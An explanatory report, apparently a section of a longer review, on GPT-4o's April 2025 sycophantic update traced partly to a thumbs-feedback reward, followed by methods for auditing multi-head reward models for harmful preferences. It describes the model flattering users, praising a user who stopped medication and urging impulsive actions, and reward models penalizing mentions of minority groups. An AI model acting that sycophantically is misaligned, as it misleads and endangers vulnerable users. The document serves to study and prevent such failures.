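Researchers have not yet published a study of that last stage, in which a policy trains on a combined reward with a harmful component. OpenAI did something similar by accident in April 2025, when it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training of GPT-4o. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users and supported bad decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

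The fullest account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, says that the model went beyond flattery to validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user-reported examples. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and the chatbot answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. A reward that ranks such an answer above advice to see a doctor has a harmful preference.

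### How a new signal changed the balance

OpenAI trains its chat models first on examples of ideal responses and then by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to earn higher ratings from several reward signals. These signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI gives no formula, but it says the signals' relative weights shape the result, much as head weights do in a multi-objective reward model.

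The April update combined several changes, including the thumbs signal, better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. The thumbs signal is informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

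OpenAI has not published the weights it gave each reward signal, but moving weight from one signal to another can change which answer gets the highest total reward, even when every individual score stays the same. Reinforcement learning repeats such comparisons many times, so even a small advantage for flattery can change how a model usually answers.

OpenAI suspects that these changes looked good separately but failed together, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a frank answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves the frank answer 0.6 ahead, but all three together put it 0.2 behind.

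### How certain the cause is

OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and said only that each change may have played a part. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, give a firmer account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that teams examined what went into the update and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

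That explanation is plausible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that LMArena users favoured the more agreeable answer most strongly when someone's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid. OpenAI could test the explanation by training the same update without the thumbs signal and comparing the two models, but it has published no such comparison.

There are also signs of causes other than the reward. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message is a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation, so a fault in it would be unrelated to the reward.

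OpenAI withdrew the April update, which employees called HH, and restored GG, the version released in late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that GG was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. This complicates the diagnosis, because if the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't explain GG's sycophancy. Users' tastes may have influenced GG by another route, since The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* describes OpenAI training GPT-4o updates on millions of users' choices between two answers. The thumbs signal therefore probably made an existing tendency worse.

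This also makes it hard to say how much harm the signal did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The update was live for only a few days, but the conversations they describe lasted months, so most of that record can't be evidence about the thumbs signal.

### What each check measured

The failure occurred even though OpenAI had evaluated the combined model before launch. The safety result in the table comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and the rest comes from OpenAI's account.

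| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of many candidate versions |
| Expert testing | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
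| A/B test | Thumbs clicks, side-by-side choices and usage among a small number of users | Positive |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None in the deployment process | None |

The safety evaluations focused on people who want to misuse the model. Sycophancy harms people who ask ordinary questions in good faith, so a model could do well on most of those tests and still encourage a user to quit their medication. OpenAI also evaluated deception and hallucination, but it used those evaluations more to track progress than to stop launches.

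The A/B test, in which OpenAI compared the reactions of users who received the new model with those of other users, had a different weakness, because one of its measures, thumbs feedback, was also the source of the new reward. If training on this feedback makes a model flatter people, the flattery should look like an improvement in a test that counts the same feedback. Held-out pairs hid the formatting fault in LoRe's code in the same way. The other measures were not much more independent. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tried HH preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily, but successful flattery would have the same effects.

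Only the expert testers noticed a problem, and accounts differ on how clearly they described it. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if the formal test reports left out the team's discussions. If the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI's managers had more specific information than a vague sense that something was wrong.

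OpenAI decided to launch the model because users in the A/B test had liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained publicly about the model's absurd praise. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and started a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

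### What critics added to OpenAI's own account

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts. OpenAI had already conceded this, calling the launch "the wrong call" and admitting that its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough and its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so the idea was not new. In a brief, Georgetown Law objected that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outside verification. It also asked three questions that OpenAI's account leaves open: how the update scored on OpenAI's internal benchmarks, what score a model needed for launch, and who approved the release. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluations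 missed the problem or detected a small change that nobody thought important.

The rollback also left doubts about the training method. Experts told Fortune (2025) that targeted fixes might bring small improvements, but that a full solution would need larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has published since

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. In the earlier statement, it had promised to change how it uses feedback so as to favour long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not say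 in either post that it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward.

The clearest change came with the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public summary of the model's safety tests, OpenAI explains that it scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users.

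OpenAI does not say whether it used the same grader for the evaluation and the reward. If it did, the model could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader recognises. Outside evidence suggests that at least some of the improvement is real. Researchers at Stanford and Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

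It is less clear whether a bad sycophancy score would now stop a launch. In November 2025, OpenAI said that its safety review before deployment now included tests for mental health and emotional reliance. These overlap with sycophancy but do not cover flattery about a business plan. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy. Neither do the safety and alignment chapters of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September. The October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), adds a section called MentalHealthBench. This may be the new evaluation that Digital Trends describes as covering everyday conversations in which too much agreement could do harm, so OpenAI may now be measuring some sycophancy under another name. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rule that a poor result blocks release.

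The August card also reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses complied with policy, compared with 96.7 per cent for the model it replaced, a statistically significant decline. OpenAI released the new model anyway, because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a favourable online result than to a warning from another test. But this online test measured undesirable responses rather than whether users were pleased, which makes it much better evidence.

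### How far the case carries

The GPT-4o update is good evidence that one component of a combined reward can help introduce an unwanted preference into a deployed model while aggregate tests look fine. It is weaker evidence about reward heads, because OpenAI described separate reward signals and did not say that they were heads of one model or shared a backbone. OpenAI also has not published how often the thumbs signal scored a harmful answer above a sound one, which an auditor would need to know to call this a case of capture.

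The thumbs signal also had a known source. When the model misbehaved, engineers had a short list of recent changes to examine, whereas someone investigating a Decomposed Reward Model would have thousands of unnamed heads. Knowing the source did not prevent the problem. Developers reading an accurate label such as "what users click on" would have learned where the preference came from, but not that it included flattery.

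OpenAI later did trace a harmless habit to a single reward signal. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward meant to encourage a playful style. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Engineers compared training outputs that mentioned the creatures with outputs for the same task that did not, and found that the Nerdy reward tended to favour the outputs with creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited.

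The habit grew by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without the Nerdy prompt. Some model-written responses also became training data for later models, which could reinforce the habit. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and still mentioned goblins. A harmful head could leave similar traces in later models. The audit also depended on someone first noticing the odd word. If the heads were unlabelled, an auditor might not know which head to suspect or what to look for.

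GPT-4o's sycophancy was easy to notice because millions of people received the same model and some of them hated it. A system that fits head weights to each user could concentrate flattery on the people who reward it, and they may be the least likely to complain. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o, in August 2025, users objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers.

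## Ways to find a harmful head and what each can miss

An auditor has to look for a harmful head before launch if the people it affects are unlikely to complain. The most direct method is to have every head score harmful and acceptable responses to the same prompts. Other methods can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, but they give weaker evidence about how a head will rank real responses.

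### Scoring matched pairs with every head

The auditor starts with prompts that each have one harmful and one sound response, matched as closely as possible in length, tone and confidence. Puri and Prakash's 799 pairs of good and bad advice are such a set, though they used it only on single-head models. Without matching, a head that simply rewards length would look safe if the sound responses were usually longer.

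A head's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the sound response higher. An accuracy near 0.5 means the head has no consistent preference, and one near 0 means it rewards harm. An accuracy near 1 is also a concern if the system can reverse the head, because reversal turns 0.95 into 0.05. Decomposed Reward Models and PReF can reverse heads, but LoRe can't, so only low accuracies matter for LoRe.

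Because PReF's columns are not unique, the auditor should score the users' reward directions instead. For cases that need separate axes, Eldagla and colleagues take the principal axes of the users' deviations from the shared direction and rotate them to make them easier to interpret. The deviations determine these axes, regardless of which columns training produced.

The test takes little compute because all the heads share one backbone, which computes each embedding only once. Eldagla and colleagues computed about 113,000 embeddings with an 8-billion-parameter model, and the GPU time cost less than $15, including a batch they discarded. A thousand pairs need only 2,000 embeddings. A laptop can then score them with 4,096 heads in seconds, using a single matrix multiplication.

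Testing so many heads can produce many false alarms. If none of the 4,096 heads has any preference between harmful and sound responses, and the auditor flags every result that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time (p < 0.05), she will flag about 0.05 × 4,096 ≈ 205 heads. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/4,096, or about 0.000012. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most 5 per cent.

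For a head with no preference, accuracy on n independent pairs has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 for 100 pairs. The corrected threshold is 4.37 standard deviations from 0.5 in either direction, so to be flagged on 100 pairs, a head's accuracy must reach about 0.72 or fall to about 0.28. Under the exact binomial test, which is slightly stricter, 72 correct pairs just miss the threshold and 73 pass. The last column of the table gives the probability of detecting a head that favours the harmful response 60 per cent of the time.

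| Independent pairs | Accuracy needed to flag a head | Chance of detecting the 60% head |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 or less, 0.72 or more | Under 1% |
| 500 | 0.40 or less, 0.60 or more | About 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.43 or less, 0.57 or more | About 98% |

With a hundred pairs, an auditor can thus find only heads with a strong preference. The pairs must also be independent. If the auditor writes five similar pairs for each of 20 prompts, and a head always ranks all five the same way, the set provides only as much evidence as 20 independent pairs. The head would then pass the corrected threshold only if it got every prompt right or every prompt wrong.

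A head's overall accuracy can hide harmful preferences in one domain. A head that scores 0.9 in seven domains of advice but 0.1 on medical questions has a safe-looking average of 0.8 when each domain has the same number of pairs. Testing the eight domains separately means 32,768 tests, but with 100 pairs per domain, the limits for distinguishing a head from chance only move to about 0.74 and 0.26, so testing by domain is worth the extra pairs.

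The main weakness of this test is that it finds only the harms the auditor has written pairs for. Because it examines heads one at a time, it can also miss harm spread thinly across many of them. For unlabelled heads, Luo and colleagues have come closest to this test by checking components against general safety benchmarks.

### Describing what a head ranks highest and lowest

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can collect the responses a head ranks highest and lowest, then have a language model describe them. Shenfeld and colleagues did this for PReF, and Wang, Mu and colleagues did it for 40 other unlabelled heads.

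Ranking pairs by margin works better than ranking single responses, because the highest raw scores might mostly reflect which prompts the head scores high.

The bigger problem is that the most extreme pairs show a head's strongest preference, which may not be its most dangerous. If a head gives neat formatting a margin of 5 and help with stalking a margin of 1, its top ten pairs will probably all be about formatting. The auditor can reduce this problem by ranking only pairs with sensitive prompts, such as questions about medicines, weapons or former partners. She needs a list of sensitive topics to do this, but she doesn't have to guess which harmful answer a head might favour.

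### Breaking the model's states into features

Sparse autoencoders can let an auditor describe units smaller than a whole head. Movva and colleagues used one to describe a dataset, while Shi and colleagues' method, SAFER, applies one to the internal states of a reward model. SAFER's autoencoder has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Shi and colleagues trained it first on general text and then on two safety datasets.

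To find features related to safety, they add up each feature's activation over all the chosen responses (h⁺) and over all the rejected ones (h⁻). The contrast score is

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. Suppose C is 100. A feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 200/500 = 0.4. A rare feature with totals of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but scores only 2/104, or about 0.02. The constant stops a few stray activations from looking important, but it also pushes rare harms down the list.

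*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares how often each feature is active in chosen and rejected responses, which has the same drawback. A feature that appears in 1 per cent of rejected responses and no chosen ones has a difference of only 0.01, so it may not be among the 128 features the method keeps in each direction. Both methods also need labelled pairs, and if the annotators preferred harmful responses, a harmful feature would look desirable.

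Shi and colleagues took the features with the largest contrasts, had GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and kept 32 that scored 5. To check the ratings, they had people and GPT-4o rate the same 500 randomly chosen features. The two scores were identical for more than 80 per cent of the features and never differed by more than two points.

This agreement can show that a feature concerns safety, but not whether it marks harm or the avoidance of harm, because the instructions give the top score to both unsafe content and refusals. GPT-4o described the feature with the highest contrast, number 1472, as content that engages in or promotes harmful material. Yet its score of +0.59 means that it was much more active in the chosen responses, which in these datasets are mostly the safer ones. Feature 11702 has the opposite mismatch. Shi and colleagues list it among the features linked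 to unsafe behaviour, but both GPT-4o and the human annotators described it as avoiding harm. An auditor who relied on the descriptions could therefore get the direction of a preference wrong.

A better check is to change a feature and measure the effect on the score. Shi and colleagues multiplied one safety feature by five and found that the scores of chosen responses rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs but by only 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. This is good evidence that the feature affects the reward mainly on safety questions, though the test used small samples and covered only one feature.

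For unlabelled heads, an auditor could use a simpler calculation from *reward-lens*, Mohammed Suhail Nadaf's software library. If the autoencoder describes the final embedding, a feature with direction d and activation f adds f × (w·d) to the score of head w. The sign of w·d shows whether that head rewards or penalizes the feature. For 4,096 heads and 16,384 features, the auditor would compute about 67 million values of w·d, which is manageable. The library includes the calculation, but Nadaf had not yet run it, even on a model with one head.

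### Building the reward from features

Developers can make the features part of the reward model instead of inspecting a finished head. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, SARM. It consists of the first half of a Llama model's layers, a frozen autoencoder that converts the last token's internal state into features, and a linear head trained on those features. Feature activations are never negative, so the sign of a feature's weight shows whether the model rewards or penalizes it.

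The weights in Zhang and colleagues' examples have sensible signs. The feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, while the feature for harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.00088. Texts that activate the harmful feature include encouragement to commit suicide and instructions for deleting evidence of a theft. To test whether the weights matter, the researchers changed the weight of one safety feature. The scores of good responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores hardly changed.

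Their largest model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an older Llama-based Skywork model, so readable features don't necessarily make a reward model worse overall. But their model scored lower on safety, at 91.3 to Skywork's 94.2.

SARM makes every weight visible, but the meaning of some features remains unclear. Some are active too rarely for Zhang and colleagues to describe, and one of them could capture a rare harmful preference. The descriptions are also loose. For example, the texts behind a feature called "Ethical considerations" include an ordinary invitation to ask more questions. SARM has one head, so it would replace a set of unlabelled heads rather than explain them. Developers could train several heads on the same features, but nobody appears to have done so.

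Feature methods also leave some of the reward unexplained. A LessWrong post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, describes features of a 7-billion-parameter preference model with effects large enough to raise the score of a bad answer. But a couple of hours' work did not explain all the differences in reward, and features for famous names and films could not be used to write bad answers that scored higher. A commenter on the post objected that many of the features looked superficial, such as a penalty for web addresses. The method may be at fault, or the model's rewards may actually depend on superficial features.

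### Scanning every word in the vocabulary

A simpler method uncovered a striking harmful preference that no one was looking for. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

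A small Gemma-based model scored words such as "love" and "wonder" highest. Its lowest-scoring tokens included slurs and words for violence, but also "blacks". In a small Llama-based model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the vocabulary. Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where people vote on which of two things they rank higher. "Black people" ranked around 200th of more than 7,000 items on the website, but its average rank among the models was 6,591.

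The models may be penalizing any mention of these groups rather than rating the groups themselves as bad. In a search for short answers, "Jews" also appeared among the lowest-scoring answers to a question about the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that the penalty is an unintended result of harmlessness training, because names of minorities appear disproportionately often in rejected examples. A policy trained on such a reward model might avoid mentioning these groups even when they are relevant.

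The ten models included ArmoRM, but the researchers used only its combined score, so they learned nothing about its 19 heads separately. The method would extend easily to individual heads, since the backbone could compute one embedding per token and every head could then use those embeddings to rank all the tokens. However, it would be difficult to read the thousands of ranked lists this would produce.

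Word lists can automate that reading. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used 54 prompts, half about good things and half about bad ones, to compare the ranks of words that psychologists associate with individual achievement, such as "success", and with relationships, such as "friends". Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and relationship words lower. An auditor could do the same for each head with lists of words for violence or for groups of people, and apply a Bonferroni correction, as Christian and colleagues did.

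The language models used to initialize the reward models already had the same difference. When the researchers trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then persisted. With a different dataset, about 100,000 pairs were enough to remove most of it. An auditor should therefore repeat the search whenever developers change the backbone, even if the preference data stay the same.

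A scan of single words can reveal prejudice or a preference for crude language, but not a preference for the wrong dose of a medicine, which takes a sentence to express. Christian and colleagues used a gradient-based search to find longer answers with extreme scores. Many of the results were ungrammatical strings of words, emoji and code that a policy would be unlikely to write.

### Comparing heads with named concepts

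An auditor can also turn a concept into a direction and measure the cosine between it and each head. A language model writes pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as how confident they sound, and the auditor averages the differences between their embeddings to get the direction. A cosine near 1 means that a head points the same way as the concept, and a cosine near −1 means that it points the opposite way. Once the auditor has the direction, comparing it with thousands of heads takes almost no time.

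The result depends on which language model wrote the texts. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models the same prompts for six concepts and compared the directions.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.953 |
| Formatting | 0.930 |
| Diversity | 0.831 |
| Fluency | 0.775 |
| Confidence | 0.758 |
| Repetition | −0.248 |
| Mean | 0.667 |

Sampling noise does not explain why the two models' texts gave different directions, because directions from two halves of the same model's texts had an average cosine of about 0.95. For repetition, the two models' directions had opposite signs, although both sets of texts looked correct. A similar reversal for a harmful concept would make a dangerous head look safe. None of the six concepts tested was a kind of harm, so nobody knows how stable a direction for a harmful concept would be. Eldagla and colleagues recommend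 averaging over several generating models or, failing that, reporting which model wrote the texts.

Different concepts can also have almost the same direction. In the same study, the directions for safety and values had a cosine similarity of 0.98, and five concepts related to quality together spanned little more than one dimension. A head that aligns with "safety" may therefore only reward good answers in general.

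Even a reliable concept direction would be a poor guide to how a head ranks responses. Eldagla and colleagues divided their users into two groups and learned a shared reward direction from each. The cosine between the directions was only 0.37, but their scores on new pairs correlated at 0.92. Responses probably vary much more along some directions than others, while a cosine weights all directions equally. Two heads can therefore have a low cosine and still rank responses in nearly the same way.

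Chance matches are a problem here too. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a concept and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. With 4,096 heads, the Bonferroni limit is about 0.07. Of the 11 concepts that Eldagla and colleagues compared with their shared direction, only confidence exceeds that limit, with a cosine of 0.077.

### Tracing where a score comes from

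Besides concept and feature analysis, reward-lens can trace a score through the backbone in two ways. Attribution measures how much each component adds to the final score. Patching replaces a component's activity on one response in a pair with its activity on the other, then measures how the score changes. Nadaf tried both on Skywork and ArmoRM, using one pair for each of three qualities. The components that added most to the score were not the ones whose replacement changed it most. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. An auditor therefore should not use attribution alone to decide what to repair.

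These tools are more useful for explaining a harmful head than for finding one, because the auditor first needs a pair that the head ranks wrongly. The library also has a quick test for biases such as sycophancy, but it comes with only one to three example pairs per bias. If 4,096 heads ranked two pairs at random, about 1,024 would rank the sycophantic answer higher both times. Users can supply more pairs, which makes this a version of the matched-pair test.

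Anyone who applies the library to a model with several heads should also request each head's direction separately. By default, the library analyses the average of ArmoRM's 19 head directions, and one harmful head could easily go unnoticed in that average.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it could catch | What it could miss | Use on unlabelled heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
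| Matched pairs | Harmful and sound responses to the same prompts | Clear preferences for the harms tested | Untested harms, weak preferences | Only with general safety benchmarks |
| Descriptions of extreme pairs | Varied pairs and a language model | Unexpected preferences with large margins | Rare harms, small margins | Yes, but without a set of harmful requests |
| Autoencoder features | A trained autoencoder, and labelled pairs for SAFER | Harms that match a recognizable feature | Rare features, preferences with a misread direction | Only on a shared direction, without a search for harm |
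| Token scanning | At least 128,000 short runs per prompt | Prejudice, crude or violent language | Harm that takes a sentence to express | None found |
| Concept directions | Contrasting texts, ideally from several models | Strong alignment with a named concept | Harms without a stable direction | Only on a shared direction |
| Attribution and patching | A pair that the head ranks wrongly | The parts of the backbone behind a score | Any harm not already suspected | None found |

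The methods work best in combination. Descriptions, features and token scans can suggest harms that the auditor had not considered, and she can then write matched pairs to test whether a head rewards them. For example, if a head is described as rewarding direct answers over refusals, a few hundred pairs about dangerous requests would show whether it rewards instructions for hurting someone.

Nobody has measured how often any of these methods would find a harmful head among thousands of harmless ones. A researcher could measure this by training one head to prefer harmful answers, hiding it among the others, and giving the whole set to auditors who don't know which head it is. Repeating the test with weaker preferences and rarer harms would show how much to trust an audit that finds no harmful head.

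## Evaluation before deployment: what to test and what to change

A developer who tests every head separately may still not know how the combined reward will treat harmful responses, because each new user or task has its own head weights. Whether separate tests are enough depends on which weights the system permits.

### The worst case over all permitted weights

Take a set of matched pairs, each with a harmful and a sound response to the same prompt. Let mₖ be head k's average margin for the harmful response over the sound one, so a negative mₖ means that the head favours sound responses on average. The combined reward is a weighted sum of head scores, so its average margin is

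w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ.

In LoRe, the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the combined margin is a weighted average of the heads' margins. Its maximum is the largest mₖ, which it reaches when all the weight is on the head with that margin. Testing heads one by one therefore does find the worst average margin under this rule. For example, if two heads have margins of −0.4 and +0.1, the worst case is +0.1, and the combined margin becomes positive once the second head has more than 80 per cent of the weight.

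PReF also allows negative weights. Doubling every weight doubles every margin without changing any ranking, so for a fair comparison let the squares of the weights sum to one. The largest average margin is then the length of the list m, √(m₁² + … + mₙ²), which occurs when the weights are proportional to m. Suppose each of 100 heads mildly favours the sound response, with mₖ = −0.1. Reversing any one head gives a margin of +0.1, but a weight of −0.1 on every head gives 100 × 0.01 = +1.0. Under LoRe's rule, the worst case for the same heads would be −0.1. Decomposed Reward Models have non-negative weights that sum to one, but their heads include reversed copies, so their worst case is +0.1.

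When weights can be negative, the worst case can't serve as a pass criterion. The length of m is zero only if no head has an average preference between harmful and sound responses, so every such model that can distinguish harmful responses from sound ones also has some weights that reward harm. It is more useful to find out which weights the fitting procedure will produce.

PReF's fitting rule gives a precise answer. Shenfeld and colleagues fit a new user's weights by logistic regression, with a penalty of β/2 times the squared size of the weights. For each question s, let dₛ be the base functions' scores for the response the user chose minus their scores for the other response, and let pₛ be the probability that the fitted model gives to that choice. Setting the gradient to zero gives w = (1/β) Σ(1 − pₛ)dₛ, so

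average harmful margin = (1/β) Σ(1 − pₛ)(dₛ·m).

Each answer therefore contributes in proportion to dₛ·m, which measures how far the chosen response leans in the harmful direction. If β is 1, pₛ is 0.6 and dₛ·m is 0.2, the answer adds 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A developer can calculate the size of dₛ·m for every question in advance and leave out the questions that could do the most damage.

If every question concerns style and dₛ·m is always close to zero, the fitted reward will hardly favour sound responses either. The penalty pulls each user's weights towards zero, so only the user's own answers can produce a preference for safety.

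In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) instead start every user from the same weights, trained so that a few small updates can fit them to a new person. If the starting weights favour sound responses, the weights fitted to a user who answers only questions about style will probably still favour them. However, training gives extra emphasis to users whose choices are hard to predict. If people with harmful tastes are among those users, this could pull the starting weights towards those tastes.

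### What an average can hide

The limits above apply to average margins, and the average can be good even when the rankings on some prompts are harmful. In this invented example, a positive number means the harmful response scored higher.

| Reward | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average | Harmful response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +3 | −1 | −10 | −2.7 | 1 of 3 |
| Head B | −1 | +3 | −10 | −2.7 | 1 of 3 |
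| Equal mixture | +1 | +1 | −10 | −2.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Worst head for each prompt | +3 | +3 | −10 | −1.3 | 2 of 3 |

The large margin on the third prompt offsets the failures on the others in the average, and the equal mixture makes more mistakes than either head alone. Testing heads separately can therefore find the worst average margin but miss the worst error rate.

When weights can't be negative, every permitted mixture correctly ranks any pair that all the heads rank correctly. No user's error rate can therefore exceed the share of pairs on which at least one head is wrong. With 100 heads, that share may be too high to be informative, and an auditor would then have to search the possible mixtures directly.

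The last row of the table matters for models with a router, such as MiCRo and ArmoRM, because their weights change with the prompt. A router could in principle pick the worst head for each prompt, so its worst average margin can be higher than any single head's.

### Six steps before release

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that finished language models received heavy scrutiny, while developers had rarely released reward models or evaluated them rigorously. Benchmarks such as RewardBench have since improved the evaluation of models with one score. No comparable standard appears to exist for unlabelled heads, and the tests below are drawn from published findings, not an established procedure. They are ordered roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most.

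The developer should begin with the training data, where missing kinds of response are easiest to add. Movva and colleagues' autoencoder features can show what a dataset can measure before anyone pays for labels. Some evidence suggests that the features reflect people's real reasons for their choices. In 60.4 per cent of 5,000 pairs, the annotator's written explanation matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3 per cent for random inactive features. Once the data is labelled, the developer should also count how often annotators chose the harmful response when the alternative was sound.

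The second step is to score matched pairs with every head, separately for each domain. The same scores can be used to test each head's reverse. This step finds heads with a strong harmful preference and supplies the values of mₖ for the third step. The third step is to calculate the worst permitted combination in each domain, which needs no further model runs and can reveal harm spread across several heads, none of which stands out alone.

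The worst case doesn't show what users will cause in practice, so the fourth step is to fit the weights to many simulated users, some with harmless tastes, some with harmful ones and some with a mixture. Hong and colleagues did something similar with their reward model, which reads example pairs instead of fitting head weights. When they reversed the labels on examples about safety and honesty, the model followed the reversed preference with up to 89 per cent accuracy on new pairs. Ordinary reward models can't do this because they stay fixed after training. Hong and colleagues present the result as a success for steerability, but an auditor should count it as a failure unless something else stops the harmful answers.

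Very small adaptation sets need many draws, because an auditor who tried only one could easily miss the bad cases. With one correctly labelled example, the same model's accuracy on a safety benchmark averaged 85.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 15.4 points over four runs. With two examples, the average was 91.3 per cent and the standard deviation was 0.9 points.

The fifth step is to train a policy on the combined reward, because training can produce high-scoring responses unlike any in the test pairs. The developer also has to choose which weights to train on. *Which Preferences to Train On?* suggests training one policy that takes the desired weights in its prompt, while an adversary keeps shifting the training towards the weights on which the policy currently performs worst. This took 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the GPU time needed to train a separate policy for each set of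 weights. The adversary selects weights that lead to low reward, so an auditor would have to change it to select weights that lead to harmful answers.

Judges that had no part in training should score the policy's answers, since a judge trained on the same votes may share their faults. Such faults can shift models' scores considerably. When Movva and colleagues flipped the LMArena votes most affected by users' dislike of refusals and recalculated the rankings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50.

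Finally, the developer should repeat the tests after any change to the backbone, even if the heads stay the same. Christian and colleagues and *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* both show how much a reward model's preferences depend on its backbone. Some versions of LoRe need particular care because Bose and colleagues allow training to adjust the backbone's earlier layers together with the heads.

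### Applying the steps to 100 heads

Luo and colleagues use 100 heads for adaptation, 50 components and their reverses. An auditor could test them on 100 independent matched pairs in each of eight advice domains. Because a reversed head only flips its component's rankings, this gives 50 × 8 = 400 distinct tests. After a Bonferroni correction, a head that ranks 30 or fewer of the 100 pairs in a domain soundly shows strong evidence of a harmful preference.

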